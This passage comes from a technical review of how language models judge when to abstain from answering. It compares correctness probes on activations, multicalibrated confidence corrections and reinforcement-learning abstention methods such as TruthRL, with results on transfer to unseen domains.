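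Some of the gains are smaller than the table suggests. In the paper's separate results for each dataset, Qwen2-1.5B averages 0.65 with training on TruthfulQA only, not 0.53, which reduces its gain from 0.32 to 0.20. GPT-2-Medium and GPT-2-Large average 0.56, so joint training didn't help them. Qwen2-7B averages 0.69, which still leaves a gain of about 0.21.

This repeats the 2020 finding that outside examples help on an unseen domain. The test is more demanding in one way, because each test set is a single unseen dataset with no source questions mixed in. The calibrator can therefore improve only by separating right answers from wrong ones within that dataset, and the 2020 calibrator was hardly better than MaxProb at this.

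The gains are also larger because single-source probes score so low to begin with. A probe has thousands of inputs, compared with the 2020 calibrator's seven, and many of them may track correctness in only one dataset. Compressing the activations to the five dimensions most related to correctness helped for the same reason. For Qwen2-7B probes trained only on TruthfulQA, compression raised AUROC by 0.10 to 0.14 on each of the other datasets. The joint probes probably also had more training examples than the single-source ones, but that is unlikely to explain much, because the number of examples made little difference in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

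Asking the model whether each answer was correct, which requires no training, did just as well on these datasets. The probability Qwen2-7B gave to "yes" had an average AUROC of 0.94, against 0.91 for the joint probe. Probes were far better only on TruthfulQA, where one trained on that dataset had an AUROC of 0.93 and asking the model had 0.48. The model rates many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA as very likely to be correct.

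Both of these studies recorded the language model's activations as it processed supplied answers that were already known to be right or wrong. An abstention system has to judge the model's own answers, including wrong ones to which the model assigns high probability. *The Confidence Manifold* compares the two cases once, on CommonsenseQA, where a detector for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. The transfer results in the table therefore probably overstate how well a joint probe would decide when to abstain.

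### A lost signal or a different direction

A probe can fail on a new dataset because the activations there contain no information about correctness, or because the information lies along a different direction. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes did not transfer between tasks and offered two explanations. Each probe may have learned quirks of its own task, in which case training on many tasks might reveal a common signal, or the tasks may share no signal.

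A three-dimensional example shows how to tell these cases apart. For each dataset, let $\delta$ be the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. A probe with direction $w$ tends to rank right answers higher if $w\cdot\delta$ is positive and lower if it is negative, and does no better than chance if it is zero. Suppose each probe uses the $\delta$ of its training data as its direction, or the sum of their $\delta$s if it is trained on two datasets.

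| Case | $\delta$ in A | $\delta$ in B | $\delta$ in new dataset C | Trained on A, tested on C | Trained on A and B, tested on C | Trained on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common signal plus quirks | (1, 2, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | −1 (reversed) | 2 (works) | works |
| Separate signals | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 (chance) | 0 (chance) | works |
| Signal lost in C | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 (chance) | 0 (chance) | fails |

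If the domains share a common signal, collecting more domains helps because their individual quirks cancel out. If the signals are separate, only labels from domain C, or from one very like it, will help. If the signal is lost, more labels of any kind will not improve this probe, and the calibrator needs other information, such as retrieved evidence or the judgement of a model with more knowledge. A developer can find out which case applies by leaving out each training domain in turn and comparing the joint probe with one trained on the omitted domain.

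By this test, Qwen2-7B's signal is mostly shared across the datasets in *The Confidence Manifold*. The GPT-2 models' signals seem more specific to each dataset. Their probes score 0.68 to 0.73 when trained on the test dataset, but barely beat chance when trained on the other three.

Testing a joint probe only on its training domains can't show whether it transfers to new ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some probes for Llama-3.3-70B failed on kinds of truthfulness they weren't trained on, one with an AUROC of about 0.28, while a probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. The paper concludes that some directions are common to all the domains. But in the second row of the example, the signals for A and B have nothing in common, and a probe trained on both domains still works on both. Its direction is (1, 1, 0), so it would fail on C.

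Using a different layer sometimes fixes a reversed signal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements classified new ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both plain and negated statements.

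A probe that scores well after retraining may still be detecting something other than correctness. *The Confidence Manifold* presents HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers, as a clear case of a signal that lies in a different direction. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.98 or more, and the two directions were almost at right angles. But even the smallest GPT-2 reached 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with 0.58 on SciQ. With a model this weak, the probe is probably separating the HaluEval answers by how they are written.

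*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) suggests checking whether a probe has learned more than wording by training a second classifier on the wording alone and transferring it in the same way. The paper applies this check to published probes for two Llama-2 models. When transferred from statements comparing the sizes of numbers to statements about Spanish translations, the wording classifier had an accuracy of 0.49 and the probes 0.97, so the probes had learned more than wording. When transferred from "larger than" statements to "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier had an accuracy of 0.00, the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model 0.07, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model 0.55.

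### Probes for long answers and for other models

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report better transfer on a model's own text in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their probes score each token as the model writes and are trained to flag invented names, dates and citations. The training data included about 25,000 responses from five models, covering general topics, biographies, citations, court cases and trivia, and was labeled by a language model with web search. They also trained versions that adapt the language model itself with LoRA.

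The table compares both kinds of probe with the best of three scores based on the model's uncertainty. Neither HealthBench's medical questions nor MATH's mathematics problems appeared in training.

| Test data | Llama-3.1-8B: uncertainty / linear / LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B: uncertainty / linear / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.76 / 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.71 / 0.87 / 0.90 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.67 / 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.87 / 0.91 |
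| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.88 |

The probes perform no worse on medical answers, where the subject is new but the task is still to spot invented details in long factual text. On mathematics, a bigger change, the linear probe for the smaller model only ties with the best uncertainty score. The form of the training data also affects transfer. Probes trained only on short trivia answers were about 0.10 behind on long answers, while probes trained only on long answers were less than 0.05 behind on trivia.

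These probes can also be used on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models and tested it on text generated by the others. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on text from the probe's own model. The probe's model processes the other model's text and the probe uses the resulting activations, so it works much like a fine-tuned language model that evaluates another model's answers.

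A probe trained on one network's activations doesn't work on another's. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a GPT-2 probe applied to GPT-2-Medium's activations had an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium, and the reverse transfer gave 0.50. Transfers between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave 0.44 to 0.48. A developer who replaces the base model can't reuse its probe on the new model, but can keep running the old model alongside it as a monitor.

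Obeso and colleagues also tested abstention on SimpleQA. Without a probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With a probe, the system stopped and abstained as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Accuracy on the answered questions rose, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider too many for practical use.

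### Correcting scores by topic and reasoning

Another approach is to correct an existing confidence score for each kind of question. Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, as well as overall. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, group answers by topic and by features of the reasoning that the model writes out before answering. The method doesn't need activations, but it could start from a probe's score as easily as from any other. They applied it to Qwen3-8B as follows:

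1. Ask the model whether its answer is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the initial score.
2. Sort the questions into topics by clustering their text embeddings.
3. Have another language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or treats two answers as plausible.
4. On labelled data, find the group $g$ and score $v$ with the largest value of $P(g,v)\,(v-u)^2$, where $P(g,v)$ is the share of all answers in that group with that score, and $u$ is the share of them that are right.
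5. Change the score of those answers to $u$, and repeat until the remaining errors are small.

When confidence scores are corrected by topic alone, overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. Among computer security questions with corrected scores between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was 50% on questions where the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, and 91% on the rest. Grouping questions by reasoning as well as topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with correcting by topic alone.

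Those gains require labelled data that represents the domain. Fedorova and colleagues also fitted the corrections on one benchmark and applied them to another. The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better, for five of the twelve transfers. PopQA consists of short questions, often about obscure people and things. The "constant" column shows the score a system would get if it gave every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on the test benchmark.

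| Fitted on → tested on | Initial score | Topics | Reasoning | Both | Both, fitted on test benchmark | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.186 |
| TriviaQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.109 | 0.166 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 0.109 | 0.166 |
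| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.112 | 0.139 |

Reasoning groups transferred better than topic groups in all twelve cases, probably because signs of doubt mean much the same thing in any subject, while topics from one benchmark may not fit the questions in another. Using both kinds of group improved on the initial score in every case except the transfer from PopQA to MMLU. Qwen3-8B gets 21% of PopQA questions right and 83% of MMLU questions, so corrections learned on PopQA make the scores for MMLU far too low.

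The constant in the last column is a harder baseline to beat. The version with both kinds of group beat it in only seven of the twelve transfers, and all five failures involved PopQA. A developer could estimate the constant from perhaps a hundred labelled answers in the new domain. But a constant can't rank answers, so a transferred score might still be useful for abstention once the developer resets the threshold. Each correction in these tests was fitted on a single benchmark. Fitting corrections on two benchmarks with very different accuracies, such as MMLU and PopQA, and testing them on a third would show whether the 2020 recipe helps here too.

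## Is a separate calibrator still worthwhile when language models can be trained to abstain?

A separate calibrator is still worthwhile, mainly because moving its threshold changes how often the system answers, and a model trained to abstain offers no comparable control. Training the base model helps, but most of the benefit seems to come from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. The two most direct comparisons, both from October 2026, used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and short factual questions, so these conclusions may not hold for larger models or other tasks.

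A model trained to abstain can respond "I don't know", and its training determines when it does. Such a model appears as a single point on a plot of risk against coverage, whereas a calibrator gives a curve.

### How reinforcement learning produces abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this training. The model generates a group of responses to each training question. The reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Each response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Here are the advantages for two invented groups of five responses.

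| Responses in the group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 abstentions, 2 wrong | – | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 3 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | +0.75 | −0.50 | −1.75 |

The same reward encourages abstention on the first question and discourages it on the second. If abstentions earned −1, like wrong answers, every response in the first group would have the same reward and the model would learn nothing from that group. Only a guess could earn +1, so the model would learn to guess. Wei and colleagues found that this two-level reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero.

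An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so answering is better than abstaining only if $p$ is above one half. If the penalty for errors is $\lambda$, the break-even probability is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 0.91 for a penalty of 10. The developer chooses the penalty, and therefore the break-even probability, before training.

### Answering better or abstaining better

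Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs by counting errors at a fixed coverage $c$. They measured how much of a trained model's advantage came from better answers and how much from better choices of which answers to withhold.

Suppose the original model gets $W$ of $N$ questions wrong. Training corrects some of the answers that the system still gives and spoils others, for a net gain of $F$. The system also withholds $X$ answers that were originally wrong. The number of errors left is $W-F-X$. Dividing by the $cN$ questions answered gives the risk:

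$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}},$$

where $r_0=W/N$ is the original error rate, $G_{\text{ans}}=F/(cN)$ is answering ability, and $G_{\text{dis}}=X/\bigl((1-c)N\bigr)$ is distinguishing ability, the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

Suppose a system initially gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. It withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, and gives the other 70. Those 70 include 16 errors, a risk of 22.9%. The formula gives the same result by subtracting 34.3 points ($30/70$ of the 80% distinguishing ability) from 57.1% ($40/70$). An outside calibrator can lower risk only by withholding answers, because it never changes them. If training also corrected seven of the 70 answers given and spoiled three, 12 errors would remain and risk would fall to 17.1%, even though the system withheld answers to the same questions.

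Zhang and colleagues applied the split to three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, without retrieved passages. They compared TruthRL with outside confidence scores for the original model, at TruthRL's coverage.

| What decides when to abstain | Distinguishing ability, % |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 59.5 |
| The model's probability that its answer is true | 74.8 |
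| Agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 84.6 |
| TruthRL | 84.3 |

The best outside score matches TruthRL at deciding when to abstain, but it requires ten extra responses per question. TruthRL still had lower risk on average, 26.9% against 31.3%. The difference comes from its answering ability, whose contribution was positive in all nine combinations of model and dataset and averaged 5.1 points.

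The match in distinguishing ability is less exact than it appears from the figures. TruthRL gives no answer when it abstains, so the split uses the original model's answer to classify each abstention. Abstaining therefore counts as a mistake if the original model got the question right, even if the trained model would have got it wrong.

### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterwards

If better answers are the main advantage, a developer can train for those alone and add a calibrator afterwards. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, then fitted a probe to the trained model's hidden states. The table gives average risk over the nine combinations, measured at the coverage of the method in the first column. R-Tuning is supervised training that teaches the model to add to each answer whether it is sure, and UCPO is a reinforcement learning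 method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk, % | Original model with probe, % | Accuracy-trained model with probe, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |
| TruthRL, abstention earns +0.5 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, abstention earns 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, abstention earns −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 25.9 |

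Even a probe on the untrained model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Training for accuracy and then using a probe beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, with a mean risk 1.5 points lower.

The calibrator's lead over TruthRL comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average. The 27 comparisons are also far from independent, because they involve three versions of TruthRL in the same nine settings, mostly at similar coverage. The result is better read as a tie, though the calibrator keeps an adjustable threshold.

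The choice of calibrator matters more after accuracy training. Training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama. When agreement among samples replaced the probe, the average lead over TruthRL shrank to 0.2 points. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it on the trained model.

### Why coverage is hard to control from inside

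In these tests, changing the reward for abstention gave only coarse control over how often a trained model answered (its coverage). TruthRL's three versions differed by less than five points of coverage in eight of the nine settings. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, raising the abstention reward from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and raising it further had little consistent effect.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such collapses. If a model answers with probability $p$, the training signal for that decision contains the factor $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001, so a model that has almost stopped answering barely learns to start again. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but the signal from that penalty contains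 the same factor, so it fades too. Because questions share the model's weights, losses on hard questions can also suppress answers to easy ones.

They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a mix of questions where answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 on a group of questions it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Che and colleagues don't think this contradicts TruthRL's success, because TruthRL's penalty is mild and its training questions may not meet the condition. They propose having the model answer every question during training, learning a confidence score alongside, and applying a threshold only in use. In their experiments a linear probe supplied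 the score, which makes the design similar to a separate calibrator.

Stating the threshold in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a given threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to follow stated thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words.

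### The case for training abstention into the model

Training the model to abstain has practical advantages. The developer runs one system, with no second model or repeated sampling, and needs no held-out labels to fit a calibrator or set a threshold at deployment. The model can also learn to answer and abstain in the same training run.

The best evidence on this question comes from *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), which trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each error penalty $\lambda$, using the harder problems in MATH. It compared these copies with a model trained to state its confidence, with abstention whenever that confidence fell below the break-even level $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The score is the number of right answers minus $\lambda$ times the number of wrong ones.

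| Penalty $\lambda$ | Stated confidence with threshold: right / wrong, % | Trained to abstain: right / wrong, % | Score gain per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 | 87.6 / 6.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 | 85.8 / 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 | 81.8 / 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 | 62.9 / 2.8 | 18.6 |

At the highest penalty, the model trained to abstain answered 66% of problems with a risk of 4%, while the alternative answered 45% with a risk of 6%. But the alternative was a weak calibrator, because Mohamadi and colleagues applied the thresholds directly to the model's stated confidence without first correcting it on labelled data. Thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 gave almost identical results, so the model seems to have stated few confidence values between them. A probe or a fitted correction might have closed part of the gap.

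Controlling the abstention rate also required training five separate models. When Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained one model on all the penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

The designs can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues applied a probe to answers from Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL. This combination sometimes beat accuracy training with a probe at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA. But the probe can't recover an answer when the model has already abstained, so it can only withhold more answers.

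### A learned selector against reinforcement learning

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs on Qwen3-14B. Its calibrator, called a selector, is a LoRA adapter that reads the question and the proposed answer. The researchers trained it on four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and calibrated its scores on another 500 questions. The baseline filter used the original model's probability that its answer was true, calibrated on the same 500 questions.

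In the reinforcement learning runs, the reward was $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and zero for an abstention, where $\tau$ is the required chance of being right. The table averages results for $\tau=0.65$ and $\tau=0.85$, neither of which was used in reinforcement learning. A model that always abstained would score zero.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage / risk, % | TriviaQA: score per 100 questions | NQ-Open: coverage / risk, % | NQ-Open: score per 100 questions |
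|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with filter | 20.2 / 23.0 | 2.42 | 10.7 / 63.6 | −3.08 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning versions | 27.6 / 22.1 | 0.91 | 10.0 / 48.5 | −2.25 |
| Learned selector | 30.9 / 14.5 | 4.25 | 9.5 / 43.0 | −1.20 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. The clearest comparison is at $\tau=0.65$, where both answered about 40% of questions and risk was 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter. At $\tau=0.85$, the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions, which accounts for most of the difference in average coverage. The selector's lead hardly changed when Terven and colleagues corrected exact-match grading errors in a sample of 150 responses.

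The study provides much less evidence about reinforcement learning. It covers one model family, with three training runs per method, and the differences between the reinforcement learning versions changed sign from run to run. Those runs also used only 504 questions, about a quarter as many as the selector used. The reward was part of the difficulty, because if every sampled response to a question is an answer, raising $\tau$ lowers all the rewards equally and leaves their advantages unchanged. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from groups that include an abstention. A longer run or a different training recipe might do better.

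### Performance on unseen domains

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so their study provides no evidence about unseen domains. Terven and colleagues tested on one, NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without passages, using the selector and its calibration from TriviaQA unchanged. The selector did better than the filter and all four reinforcement learning versions, but its score was below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

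The selector's ranking transferred better than its confidence levels. On NQ-Open, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.65 for the original model's score, but 46% of its answers at $\tau=0.65$ were wrong, when that threshold should allow at most 35%. Moon found a similar problem with a simpler calibrator that corrects the model's own probability that its answer is true. When fitted on TriviaQA and used with a threshold of 0.75, this calibrator did worse on PopQA than always abstaining. When fitted on PopQA, it was too cautious on TriviaQA.

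TruthRL has the most encouraging transfer results. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested on three other datasets. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved passages.

| Test data | Original model: right / wrong, % | Trained for accuracy only: right / wrong, % | TruthRL: right / wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (training benchmark) | 48.8 / 43.5 | 60.3 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 |
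| Natural Questions | 44.9 / 50.7 | 59.5 / 40.5 | 53.7 / 24.9 |
| HotpotQA | 44.6 / 49.0 | 62.9 / 37.0 | 52.3 / 14.9 |
| MuSiQue (several linked facts) | 12.5 / 73.0 | 26.1 / 73.7 | 15.0 / 15.9 |

Errors fell by at least half on every unseen dataset other than GSM8K, and correct answers increased. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that differs more from the training data, errors fell only from 16.3% to 12.7%. Mohamadi and colleagues also report transfer between two sets of medical exam questions.

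The accuracy-only column shows the results an outside calibrator would start from. To match TruthRL on HotpotQA, the calibrator would have to withhold about a third of the accuracy-only model's answers, and 68% of the withheld answers would have to be wrong, compared with 37% if it withheld answers at random. A good calibrator might manage that, but Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL only with other ways of prompting or training the model.

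A calibrator can also be easier to correct for a new domain. If it still ranks answers well, the developer only needs to set a new threshold. A model trained to abstain needs another training run if it abstains too often or too rarely, and the reward experiments suggest that its new coverage would be hard to predict.
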